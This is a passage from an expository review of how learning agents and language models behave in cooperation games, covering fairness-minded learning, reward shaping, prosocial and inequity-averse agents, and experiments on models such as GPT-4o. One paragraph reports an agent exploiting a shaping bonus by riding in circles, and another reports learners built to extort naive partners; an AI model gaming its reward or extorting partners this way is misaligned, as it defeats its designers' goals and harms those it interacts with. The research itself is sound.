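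Equal payoffs aren't always fair. Suppose one player's gift is worth 5 to the recipient, the other's is worth 2, and each giver gives up 1. Mutual cooperation then leaves one player with 4 and the other with 1, although both give up the same amount. McAvoy and colleagues tried a version of the rule that compares the players' payoffs with what they would be if the two swapped strategies. By that standard, mutual cooperation is fair, and over 99% of pairs with one such learner reached it. To use this version, though, someone first has to decide which of one player's actions corresponds to which of the other's.

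### How long the learners have

So far, each learner has kept the same objective. McAvoy and colleagues also let the learning rules compete. Learners adjust their strategies on a short timescale, and the rule whose users have earned more on average becomes more common on a longer one. The result depends on the *learning horizon*, the number of chances learners get to revise their strategies before their payoffs are compared.

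In the donation game with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, selfish learning wins if the horizon is shorter than about 20 steps, because the fairness-minded learner has lost payoff by being generous early and its partner has not yet responded. With a somewhat longer horizon, whichever rule starts out common enough takes over. With a horizon longer than about 60 steps, fairness-minded learning spreads even if only one learner in a thousand starts with it.

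A selfish learner never earned less than its fairness-minded partner in any of the games. But selfishness is still at a disadvantage in a large population, as it was with the visible altruist in the externality game. With a long horizon, a fairness-minded learner earns about 1 with either type of partner, while a selfish one earns about 1 with a fairness-minded partner and usually almost nothing with another selfish learner. The disadvantage comes from selfish learners meeting each other, which seldom happens once they are rare, so selection against the last few should be weak.

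Fairness on its own brings no evolutionary advantage in this model. In the battle of the sexes, two players want to coordinate but disagree about which option is better. Selfish pairs reached an efficient outcome in over 99% of runs but a fair one in only 32%. Pairs with one fairness-minded learner reached a fair outcome in over 99% of runs, but average payoffs stayed the same, so neither learning rule could drive out the other.

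McAvoy and colleagues chose σ separately for most games, usually to maximise the fairness-minded learner's payoff. This gave the fairness-minded learner an advantage that selfish learners did not have, but a single value of 0.25 produced broadly similar results.

### What people did against generous and extortionate programs

McAvoy and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Christian Hilbe and others in which 60 students played 60 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. The students didn't know that their opponent was a computer program. In each round, the players got 30 cents each if both cooperated and 10 cents each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 cents and the cooperator got nothing.

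The programs used *zero-determinant strategies*, which let one player impose a linear relationship between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other does. Students facing the strongly extortionate program gained only a third as much over the mutual-defection payoff as the program did. Students facing the strongly generous program fell short of the mutual-cooperation payoff by only a third as much as the program did. *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games* (McAvoy, Sehwag and colleagues, 2025) extends these strategies to games whose circumstances change over time.

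A student who cared only about money should have learned to cooperate with both programs. Always cooperating instead of always defecting would have raised the student's average from 10 to about 19 cents a round against the extortionate program, and from about 22 to 30 cents against the generous one. But the extortionate program would have earned about 37 cents a round if the student always cooperated.

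Students cooperated 31.3% of the time with each of these programs in the first three rounds. By the last three, they cooperated 85.4% of the time with the generous program but only 33.3% with the extortionate one. In simulations, selfish learners came to cooperate equally with both programs, while fairness-minded learners cooperated fully only with the generous one. Two milder programs produced a smaller difference that could have been due to chance.

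The students' refusal to cooperate with the extortionate program is evidence that they cared about fairness, but not that they cared about joint gain, which would have been a reason to cooperate. A selfish person could also have reason to refuse if they thought the opponent was human and might be persuaded to offer better terms.

### Opponents designed to exploit learners

Selfish learners are easier to exploit. McAvoy and colleagues built a coercive learner that first tries to earn twice as much as its partner and only then tries to raise their total payoff. Against a selfish learner in the donation game, it averaged 1.18, more than the 1 that a fairness-minded learner can expect. Its partner averaged 0.59, still much more than a selfish learner usually earns with another selfish learner. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), agents that took their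 partners' learning into account also extorted unequal cooperation from naive learners.

Coercion works poorly when coercive learners meet, because two players can't each earn twice as much as the other unless both earn nothing. Refusing an extortionate partner only lowers a player's own payoff if the partner is a fixed program, but it can help if the partner is able to change. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) describes strategies against which an extortionate player does best by offering an equal split. Those strategies are fixed, whereas a fairness-minded learner keeps adjusting, so the learner may not hold out in the same way.

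### Noisy learners and slow learners

Later work has found other departures from efficient selfish learning that can benefit the learner. In *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026) kept the two timescales but let learners differ in how strongly they respond to payoff differences. A less sensitive learner more often makes changes that lower its own payoff.

In one of the hawk-dove games studied by Couto and colleagues, a player who yields to a fighter gets 0.1, the fighter gets 1.5, and two fighters get nothing. A noisy learner that has been yielding loses only 0.1 by fighting back, so it switches 45% of the time when it reconsiders. Its more sensitive partner then has reason to yield, which leaves the noisy learner with 1.5. Selection in this game led to a moderate level of noise. In most prisoner's dilemmas, however, learners became increasingly sensitive,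 defected more and earned less. Those players could choose only whether to cooperate or defect, so a noisy learner's occasional cooperation gave its partner no reason to cooperate in return. When players chose between tit-for-tat and constant defection instead, noisy learning could survive under some conditions.

Some researchers build fairness into the learning algorithm. Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, balance individual and collective objectives when the two conflict. Others have given deep-learning agents an aversion to unequal rewards.

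Selfish learners can sometimes reach cooperation without any distortion of their payoffs. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 of them, each playing against all the others and changing its strategy in whatever direction most increased its own payoff. When they all learned at the same rate, everyone ended up defecting. When their learning rates varied enough, they arrived at a generous form of tit-for-tat that always returns cooperation and forgives about half of all defections. Both populations at first stopped forgiving defection. But in the population with varied rates, some slow learners were still rewarding cooperation, which eventually made it worthwhile for the others to cooperate again.

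In a stable pair, there are no other learners to keep rewarding cooperation in this way. Wolfe and Plotkin found that small random changes in strategy also led a population of equally fast learners to cooperate, but that an isolated pair with the same kind of changes still ended up defecting.

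## Learning agents given rewards for helping others

In fairness-minded learners, concern for others is part of the rule for accepting or rejecting a new strategy, but engineers more often build it into the reward. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that have led to more reward. The agent isn't told which actions are right, so what it learns to do depends on what the reward is based on.

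Learning is slow when rewards are rare or arrive late, so designers often add terms to the reward to guide the agent, a practice called *reward shaping*. One such term is a share of what other agents gain. The agent then acts on perceived payoffs that its designer has deliberately distorted, while the true payoff is still what its owner gains.

### Bonuses that leave the game as it was

Shaping can go wrong even with a single agent. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle and rewarded it for riding towards a goal, but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give a simplified version in which every step has a reward of −1 and every step in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. A step forward and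 a step back then give a total reward of 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent can collect reward forever without reaching the goal.

The slides explain a solution that Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, had found. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and pays the agent for the change in potential when it moves from *s* to *s*′:

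*F*(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Here γ is the factor by which the agent discounts a reward that arrives one step later. The cyclist now loses its bonus when it turns back. Over a whole run, the added rewards come to

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … = −Φ(*s*₀)

because every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sum depends only on where the agent started. Shaping of this kind therefore changes the value of every way of behaving by the same amount, and the best one remains the best.

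*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extended the result to several agents. With the others' behaviour held fixed, the same cancellation applies to each agent, so its best replies stay the same and so do the Nash equilibria. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) also proved the converse, that any shaping term without this form may change the equilibria of some game.

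Agents can still end up at a different equilibrium. In Devlin and Kudenko's test, one of two agents chose between a safe route worth 9 and a risky route, where they gained 10 if their next actions matched and lost 10 if they didn't. The agents learned to match 72% of the time without shaping and 100% of the time with potentials that favoured matching. With potentials that favoured mismatching, they took the safe route, which is also an equilibrium. They learned to mismatch only when Devlin and Kudenko gave them a large bonus for it and never subtracted it later.

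A reward for helping resembles that last bonus. In the donation game, a welfare weight of α adds 3α to an agent's reward whenever it gives. To fit the formula, the designer would have to subtract the 3α before the end of the episode, and the agent would again have no reason to give. The added reward produces cooperation in this game only because the agent perceives a different game, in which giving is the best choice once α exceeds 1/3.

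If the game with true payoffs already has a good equilibrium, agents may need the added reward for helping others only to find it. The designer could later remove the reward, and no agent would have a reason to change its behavior. In the donation game, however, an agent that lost the reward would soon learn to defect.

### Prosocial agents in stag hunts

A stag hunt has such an equilibrium. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) asked whether someone who controls only one agent, and cares only about that agent's payoff, should also reward it for its partner's payoff.

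In their simplest game, an agent that forages always earns 1, and two that hunt together earn 2 each. Suppose an agent that hunts alone loses 2. By hunting instead of foraging, a selfish agent gains 1 if its partner hunts and loses 3 if its partner forages, so it hunts only if it thinks its partner is at least 75% likely to hunt. An agent with α = 1 also counts the 4 that its partner loses when left to hunt alone. It therefore gains 5 if its partner hunts and still loses 3 if its partner forages, so it hunts if it thinks its partner is at least 37.5% likely to. Pairs that learn from each other's choices are then more likely to end up hunting, because each time one agent hunts, the other becomes more confident that it will hunt again.

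Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that raising either player's concern for the other widens the range of starting beliefs that lead to joint hunting. For an agent to hunt regardless of what it expects its partner to do, its welfare weight must exceed its loss from hunting alone divided by its partner's gain when it does so. This is the same ratio of cost to benefit as in the donation game. In the game above, a forager gains nothing when its partner hunts alone, so no welfare weight is high enough and the starting beliefs always matter.

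When they trained pairs by reinforcement learning, one prosocial agent did almost as much good as two. The results were less consistent in larger games:

- When four agents each played only with a fifth, central one, making just the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that everyone would hunt. When all five played with each other, a single agent had little influence.
- In a game where the least hard-working of five players determined everyone's success, coordination remained poor even when all five were prosocial.
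- In a game on a grid, an agent could pick a young plant for 1 point or wait until it matured, when picking it gave both agents 2. One prosocial agent helped here, because a partner could easily discover the value of waiting.
- In another grid game, the stag chased the nearest agent, and two agents seldom stepped on it together by chance. One prosocial agent made little difference, because it too learned to avoid the stag.

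In the successful cases, an agent benefits from its distorted payoffs because they change what its partner learns. Peysakhovich and Lerer say that an agent does better to be selfish if its partner doesn't adapt. They also warn that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma.

### Guilt and envy in groups of five

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, took on social dilemmas directly. They borrowed a model of human fairness that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had published in 1999. Among *N* agents, agent *i* with reward *r*ᵢ perceives

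*r*ᵢ − *a* × (total by which others are ahead of it)/(*N* − 1) − *b* × (total by which it is ahead of others)/(*N* − 1)

Hughes and colleagues liken the *a* term to envy and the *b* term to guilt. In the donation game, a player that exploits a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with −1, so it perceives 3 − 4*b*. If *b* is above 1/4, this is less than the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation, so the player perceives the same kind of game as the guilt-prone player in the discussion of secret handshakes.

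Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents in two video games, where an agent earned a reward of 1 for each apple it collected. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply, which earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. In both games, agents could also fine each other, which took 1 from the agent that imposed the fine and 50 from its target.

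Since agents collect apples at different moments, the formula compares running totals in which older rewards gradually fade. The best results came from *a* = 5 and *b* = 0.05. Even a guilt weight as small as 0.05 can affect an agent, because the formula subtracts a penalty at every step until the agent's lead fades. If the running total keeps 95% of its value from one step to the next, being one apple ahead of everyone reduces the agent's reward by 0.05 × 20 = 1 over time, as much as the apple was worth.

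Ordinary selfish learners did badly in both games. In Cleanup, groups of five guilt-prone agents reached a high total reward, and two of the five regularly cleared large amounts of waste. Envy did not help there. In Harvest, guilt helped a little and envy helped much more, even when only one of the five agents was envious, because that agent fined the others for taking too much. If one rival is 50 ahead and everyone else is level, a fine reduces the envious agent's penalty for being behind (the *a* term) from 62.5 to 5 and takes only 1 from its own reward, which gives it a motive to fine that a selfish agent lacks. The group preserved its apples but lost a huge amount of reward to fines.

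The added guilt and envy terms also helped by changing a learner's reward almost immediately after it acts. The harm from overharvesting appears much later, when the learner can't easily connect it to the act. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt signal in Cleanup, its benefit disappeared.

### What later work changed

Hughes and colleagues' agents look only at past rewards, so an agent that has just cleaned the river seems badly off even if apples are about to grow. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) uses expected future rewards instead and combines concern for others' gains with concern for equality. Its agents earned more in total and shared rewards more equally than inequity-averse agents did.

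Inequity aversion can also backfire when agents face different payoffs. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, give the example of two prisoners, one of whom has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. These are the years each serves:

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 1 and 6 | 3 and 5 |
| First defects | 0 and 8 | 2 and 7 |

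If both cooperate, the second prisoner serves five years more than the first. If the second prisoner defects instead, he serves one year less and narrows the gap to two years. Envy therefore gives him another reason to defect, although the prisoners are cooperating equally. Demir and colleagues instead rescale each agent's running reward between its lowest and highest values so far. Mutual cooperation then counts as 0.67 for both prisoners, while a defector scores 1 and the cooperator it exploits scores 0. In unequal versions of the video games, agents with this correction learned to cooperate faster than those trained with existing methods.

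Another limitation is that the agents need to know each other's rewards, which is rarely possible outside a simulation. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) had each agent learn to predict its own reward, then use what it had learned to estimate other agents' rewards from what it saw them do. Agents still had access to each other's observations and actions during training. In two of three games, including Cleanup, the best of these agents did as well as agents that saw the true rewards. In the third, a harvesting game, seeing the true rewards raised total production, but almost all of the increase went to one agent.

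### Households that take turns

*Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (Perera, de Nijs and Garcia, 2026) studies agents whose owners can choose whether to use them, unlike the agents in these games. Households let software schedule their appliances, and electricity costs more when many appliances run at once.

In their example, two households each want to run a 5-kilowatt appliance for ten hours, starting at the same time. A kilowatt-hour costs $5 when one appliance is running and $10 when both are. Each hour of delay costs a household $30 in inconvenience.

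| | Household that moves | Other household | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither moves | $500 | $500 | $1,000 |
| One moves by one hour | $505 | $475 | $980 |
| One moves by ten hours | $550 | $250 | $800 |

Neither household gains by moving its appliance use, so together they keep paying $1,000 a day, although $800 is possible. Moving by ten hours costs a household $50 and saves its neighbour $250, a cost-to-benefit ratio of 1/5. Unlike in a donation game, the households can't both help at once, because if both move, their appliances overlap again and each household pays $800. They need to take turns, which costs each of them $800 over two days instead of $1,000.

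Selfish households can keep this up if one begins at the preferred time, the other begins late, and each then does what the other did the day before. The household that starts late first loses $50 that day in the hope of saving $250 the next. This is worthwhile if the probability δ of another day is above 1/5, again the ratio of cost to benefit. However, it is also an equilibrium for both households to always insist on the preferred time.

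Perera and colleagues simulated two populations from 1,000 random starting mixtures of strategies to find out which equilibrium learners would reach. More successful strategies spread over time. The cost-to-benefit ratio was 0.5, as it would be if each hour of delay cost $37.50. With δ = 0.51, most runs ended with everyone insisting on the preferred time. More runs ended in turn-taking when δ was 0.95.

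They then added a bonus to the agents' reward, which an agent receives only if three conditions hold:

1. It has cooperated, meaning that it accepted a higher cost than its best reply would have given it and so lowered the price for others.
2. Its own cost is below its average.
3. The population's cost is below its average.

The bonus is Ω × (cost of cooperating)/(the agent's total cost), where Ω is a large number that the designer chooses. In the two-household example, an agent that takes turns for two days gives up $50 on the day it moves and pays $800 in total, so its bonus is Ω/16. An agent that never moves gets no bonus because it hasn't cooperated with anyone. An agent that moves on both days while its neighbour never does pays $1,100, more than the usual $1,000, and also gets no bonus. The conditions therefore keep the agent from learning the unconditional generosity that hurt the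 simple altruist. The agent can check them using only the total demand and the resulting prices, without knowing its neighbours' preferences.

With the bonus, the simulated populations came to take turns even at δ = 0.51. Perera and colleagues also trained agents in a fuller model of appliance scheduling, where pairs again learned to alternate. In a version with four appliances and two equilibria, they reached the better equilibrium more often.

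When δ is above the cost-to-benefit ratio, turn-taking is already an equilibrium with true costs, so the bonus only helps the agents find it. Below that ratio, the bonus makes two agents take turns even though this may leave one of their owners worse off. With a ratio of 0.5 and δ = 0.2, the household that moves first would pay an average of about $563 a day, more than the $500 it would pay without coordination.

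### Free riding by households without the agent

Perera and colleagues also paired agents that receive the bonus with agents that learn from true costs alone. At low δ, the agent with the bonus was more likely to be the one that moved first. The household that moves second enjoys the cheap slot immediately and may never have to return the favour. Using their formulas with the $37.50 inconvenience cost, turn-taking gives these average daily costs:

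| Probability of another day | No coordination | Moves first | Moves second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | $500 | $498 | $377 |
| 0.95 | $500 | $442 | $433 |

Perera and colleagues conclude that adopting such an agent is safe, because a household that has one pays less than if neither household did, whether or not its neighbour also adopts one. But at δ = 0.51, nearly all the gain can go to the household without the agent. If the adopter always moved first, the second household would expect to pay about $377 without an agent and $438 with one, because adopting would mean giving up its guaranteed advantage. Each household would therefore prefer the other to buy the agent.

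The problem nearly disappears when δ is high, and neighbours who share a grid usually do so for years. But people may care much more about this month's bill than next year's, which has the same effect as a low δ. The analysis of mixed adoption covers only two parties with one appliance each. In a city, one household's delay barely changes the price, so its agent would have more trouble telling whether anyone had returned the favour.

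### How large the added term should be

Designers usually choose the size of a social term by trying several values. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, instead tried to measure it in people. They used data from 40 participants who chose between a safe payment and a lottery, sometimes for a partner as well as themselves, and regularly rated their happiness. Mehta and Shah defined guilt as how much more a participant's happiness fell after the partner's bad result when the participant, rather than the partner, had made the choice. They estimated it at 1.118.

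They then trained pairs of agents on a similar task. If an agent chose the lottery and its partner got less than the lottery's average, the agent lost an amount equal to the shortfall times its guilt weight.

| Guilt weight | Safe choices | Total return per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 22.7 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 20.4 |
| 1 | 40% | 20.1 |
| 1.118 | 46% | 18.4 |

People chose the safe payment 48% of the time when a partner was involved, so the measured weight gave the closest match. This is weak support for the method, because the estimated weight has a standard error of 7.39, making it compatible with anything from about −13 to 16, and Mehta and Shah trained each version only once. The table is better evidence of how sensitive behaviour is to the weight. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 had little effect, but raising it from 0.5 to 1 more than doubled the share of safe choices.

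The more human-like agents also had lower returns, though the penalty itself could account for part of the drop. A designer who wants agents to behave like people would choose a different weight from one who wants them to earn as much as possible.

The donation game's threshold, a welfare weight of 1/3, is even sharper. But an agent with a welfare weight above 1 may give up more than its partner gains, so Peysakhovich and Lerer mostly avoid such weights. They also point out that if an agent has little influence on others' rewards, including those rewards in its own mainly adds noise and slows learning. In Perera and colleagues' training runs, the bonus received 99% of the weight whenever its conditions held, and the household's actual cost received 1%. The three conditions therefore have to identify cooperation correctly, because the cost does little to correct a mistake.

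### Who would deploy such an agent

An owner who cares only about profit has reason to use a prosocial agent in a stag hunt with a partner that is still learning. Once the partner reliably hunts stag, the owner can switch to a selfish agent, which will keep hunting stag.

Guilt-prone agents for Cleanup would be harder to sell to individual owners. Hughes and colleagues found that cooperation succeeded only when these agents made up a large part of the group, and called them "quite exploitable". An owner who replaced a guilt-prone agent with a selfish one could collect apples while the others cleaned. The likely customer is therefore somebody who controls the whole group, such as a company with a fleet of robots or a platform that can set rules for everyone on it.

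Such a customer could also reward every agent with the group's total. Hughes and colleagues argue against this because an agent then gets credit for rewards it did nothing to produce, a problem that grows with the size of the group. Agents trained this way also come to depend on the partners they trained with. In Harvest, by contrast, one envious agent is enough to police a group of selfish agents. But Hughes and colleagues measured success by the group's results, which don't show whether the owner of the agent that gives up reward to fine the others would benefit overall.

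Even if everyone uses the same kind of agent, some owners may want to leave. Mohamed and colleagues found that the most productive groups often left one agent with almost no reward, because one agent has to do a job such as cleaning the river or holding the door while the others collect the reward. They gave each agent a record of how well everyone had done in earlier episodes, and an agent that had been ahead then valued its own gains less. In a game where some agents must pull a lever that reduces their own reward so that others can escape, the agents then shared that job instead of always leaving it to the same ones.

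## Whether language models act on distorted payoffs

The agents trained for Cleanup or for scheduling appliances learned from rewards that their designers had written down, so the distortions were documented. A language model, by contrast, first learns to continue human writing and is then trained further to be an assistant. It usually receives a particular game's payoffs as words and numbers in a prompt, and researchers have to infer from its choices which payoffs it acts on.

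In an early study, Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 with people in standard economic games. According to *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4's choices fell within the human range, and where they differed from typical human choices, they tended to be more cooperative and altruistic.

Cooperation doesn't have to come from concern for the other player, though. A model might expect the other player to cooperate, repeat what it has absorbed from the many texts about the prisoner's dilemma, or misread the numbers. These explanations make different predictions about what happens when the game changes:

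| Explanation | What should affect the choice | What should not |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for the other player | The ratio of cost to benefit | Multiplying every payoff by ten |
| Belief about the other's choice | Information about the partner, or the prospect of more rounds | New names for the options |
| Imitation of familiar texts | The story and the wording | The ratio of cost to benefit |
| Misreading the numbers | The way the numbers are written | Information about the partner |

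The explanations overlap in practice, since a model could have learned concern for others from the texts it imitates, but the predictions still rule out many possible results.

### GPT-4o and the models that followed it

Lu and colleagues had the August 2024 version of GPT-4o play a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's choice. In one version, two cooperators get 45 points each and two defectors get 15 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the cooperator gets 10. When the first player had cooperated, GPT-4o cooperated 90% of the time, though defecting would have earned it 45 more points. People in an earlier experiment cooperated 15% of the time in that position. Optimism about what the other player would do can't explain GPT-4o's choice, because the other player had already moved.

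GPT-4o also cooperated 94% of the time when it moved first. It estimated that the other player had a 63% chance of cooperating in response to cooperation and a 32% chance in response to defection. By those estimates, cooperating would earn GPT-4o 32 on average, and defecting would earn it 39.

Simple altruism doesn't explain GPT-4o's choices any better. After the first player defects, cooperating lowers the second player's payoff by 5 and raises the first player's by 75, so anyone who values the other player's payoff at more than 1/15 of their own would cooperate. GPT-4o did so 2% of the time. After the first player cooperates, cooperating in return lowers the second player's payoff by 45 and raises the first player's by only 35, so an altruist would have to value the other player's payoff at about 1.3 times their own to do it.

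Guilt about being ahead does fit. Lu and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o acted as if each point of advantage over the other player cost it 0.61 points, compared with 0.24 for people. Getting 90 while the other gets 10 is then worth about 41, a little less than the 45 from cooperating. With the human weight it is worth about 71. (Both figures leave out a small term for *homo moralis* reasoning, which had a weight of only 0.05 in GPT-4o.)

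Lu and colleagues doubt that these weights describe anything inside the model. They suspect a fixed rule, roughly "cooperate when possible", because GPT-4o's choices hardly changed across six sets of payoffs while people's changed a lot. A guilt weight of 0.61 also predicts returning cooperation in all six, which weakens that evidence. A robustness check provides stronger evidence. With the exact instructions given to the human participants, GPT-4o kept cooperating even after the first player defected. The payoffs were the same, and guilt gives no reason to cooperate after a defection.

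In the same games, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, small reasoning models from 2025, almost never cooperated and expected little cooperation from others. So not all language models are generous. Their reasoning training might explain the difference from GPT-4o, but the models differ in other ways too.

### The same models before and after further training

A cleaner test follows one model through its training. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) did this for seven families of small open models released between 2023 and 2025: OLMo 3 7B, SmolLM2 1.7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, InternLM2 7B, DeepSeekMath 7B and Nemotron-Cascade 8B, which starts from Qwen3. It tested each family at three stages. The *base* model has only learned to predict text. *Supervised fine-tuning* then trains it on demonstrations of good answers, and a last stage rewards answers that people prefer or that get a high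 automatic score.

Copies of a model played each other for 200 rounds, and saw up to the last 40. The prompt put the chance of another round at 99%. One of the games was a three-player donation game, in which each gift benefits both of the others. These are the average rates of giving:

| Total benefit divided by cost | Base | After fine-tuning on demonstrations | After preference or reward training |
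|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 54% | 16% | 12% |
| 2 | 53% | 13% | 9% |
| 1.4 | 54% | 14% | 9% |
| 1.1 | 54% | 13% | 9% |

An agent motivated by concern for the others would give only if its welfare weight were above 0.42 in the top row and above 0.91 in the bottom row. The base models gave equally often in both rows, and their rate was close to 50%, as it would be if they chose at random, so it is poor evidence of altruism. Their choices weren't random in every game, though. When one volunteer was enough to benefit everybody, the rate of volunteering fell from 81% to 70% as the cost rose.

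Further training made the models less cooperative and, in most of the games, more responsive to costs and benefits. Most of the drop in cooperation had happened by the end of training on demonstrations. The trained copies earned less than the base copies, so they were no better at serving their own interests. Even selfish players can sustain cooperation when there is a 99% chance of another round.

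Part of the problem was how the models used earlier rounds. Liu and colleagues compared games in which models could see two rounds of history with games in which they could see forty. Across six games, the longer history lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 after fine-tuning on demonstrations and 11 after the last stage of training. The difference between the last two figures could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that when one model defects, its partner withdraws, and that this withdrawal leads to more once it appears in the history.

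Liu and colleagues also tested whether models cooperate for the sake of future rounds by giving them invented histories and asking for a single decision. In the donation game, averaged over the three stages, models gave 61% of the time when the prompt described the round as the last and 64% when it described a 99% chance of another. The prospect of future rounds therefore explains very little of the giving in this game. It had a larger effect when models shared a resource, raising restraint by 15 points.

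The 61% is also far above what the trained models achieved when they played each other. These models seem fairly generous if judged only by the single decisions, but the trained ones seem selfish when only the long games are considered.

Evidence from inside a model also indicates that the cooperative tendency predates assistant training. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) examines Llama 3 8B (2024) with a method that reads off which answer the network favours at each layer. In the base model, the probability of cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma passes 0.60 by layer 13, reaches about 0.99 by layers 27 and 28, and stays high. The version trained to follow instructions shifts back towards defection in the final layer. At least in this model and game, the result favours imitation over helpfulness training as the source of the generosity.

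Later training doesn't always change cooperation in the same direction. Liu and colleagues tracked Nemotron-Cascade through seven training stages and found that a late stage of reinforcement learning on instruction following made it more cooperative again. A long history still reduced its cooperation more than it reduced the base model's.

### Expecting the partner to do the same

More recent models often respond to information about the other player, mostly in a self-interested way. *Exploit or conform?* (Klingborg, Cimpeanu and Stewart, 2026) tested three open models from 2026: Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Muse Glimmer 30B. In its snowdrift game, each player gains 3 if at least one does a job that costs 1.5, and they split the cost if both do it. The prompt gave the share of the wider community that thought it good to cooperate.

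Suppose a selfish player takes that share, *x*, as the chance that its partner will cooperate. Cooperating then brings 1.5 + 0.75*x* and defecting brings 3*x*, so defecting is better once *x* passes 2/3. With the plainest prompt, cooperation in all three models collapsed at about that point, as the models exploited the community's good intentions. But they did not defect consistently when the share reached 100%, although a selfish player certainly should.

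Cooperation rose with the community's support only when the prompt said that the user also cared about conforming and being consistent. In a prisoner's dilemma, the models almost never cooperated unless the prompt mentioned these motives. Even then, when they could also state publicly what others ought to do, they endorsed cooperation but defected, so what they say about a norm is a poor guide to whether they will follow it.

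In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave models a score from 0% to 100% for how similar the other player's decisions were to their own. They tested GPT-4o from November 2024 and eight models from 2025 or 2026: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. Without a score, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time in a prisoner's dilemma played once.

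The donation game shows why a score might matter. Suppose two players are about to defect, and one thinks that if it switches to cooperation, the other will too with probability *b*. Its expected payoff from switching is then the same as that of a rare altruist who meets another altruist with probability *b*, so it expects to gain by switching when *b* is above 1/3, the ratio of cost to benefit. In the game that Kundu and colleagues used, the threshold is 1/2.

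Six of the nine models followed this pattern roughly. They always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, and they reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, later than the theory allows. The other three did not:

- GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most, 70% of the time, at a score of 80%, and not at all at 100%.
- GPT-4o mixed the two choices at every score.

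Kundu and colleagues collected only ten answers for each score, so the percentages are rough, but the differences between models are too large to be due to chance.

In their written reasoning, the models mostly justified cooperation as the best way to raise their own payoff, and seldom mentioned the total for both players. Written reasoning may not show what produced a choice, but the choices support the same conclusion, because concern for the other player would have led to some cooperation even without a score. These models seem to combine selfish payoffs with a belief that the partner's choice is correlated with their own.

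Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether that belief is a mistake. *Causal* decision theorists hold that a player should defect however similar the partner is, because its choice can't affect the partner's. *Evidential* decision theorists treat a player's own choice as evidence about what a similar player will do, so they recommend cooperating when the partner is similar enough. For two copies of one model, the expectation that their choices will match may be correct. Kundu and colleagues cite an evaluation by Anthropic for Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 model, in which more capable models were more favourable to the evidential view.

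Some of the models clearly misjudged the evidence, however. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated because of scores based on random coin tosses or die rolls. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told that a score existed but was unavailable. Five of the models rated their similarity to each other from samples of answers and reasoning, and gave high scores even on a difficult exam where their answers often differed.

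Errors of this kind can help models cooperate. When the similarity scores were based on how often the models actually agreed on that exam, the scores were low and nearly all the models defected. With the models' own inflated scores for the same exam, the average player obtained about 62% of the possible gain from cooperation. But a model that overrates its similarity to GPT-5.4 mini would cooperate with a partner that always defects. Cooperation was also much harder to achieve with more than two players.

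### The same game in different units

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number changes nothing in standard game theory. An altruist who gives up 0.01 so that its partner gains 0.03 must value the partner's payoff at more than 1/3 of its own, just as it would if the amounts were 1 and 3. Guilt and envy over the payoffs scale by the same number, as do the gains from future cooperation. A player who cares only about the stated payoffs, however it combines them, has no reason to respond to the rescaling unless it expects its partner to.

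Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) used this as a test in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. Five commercial models from 2025 and 2026 each played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against a copy of themselves. The game was presented as a criminal interrogation with penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10, which the researchers multiplied by ten different factors, ranging from 0.01 to 1,000. They ran the games in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. One line in each player's prompt described it as cooperative or selfish.

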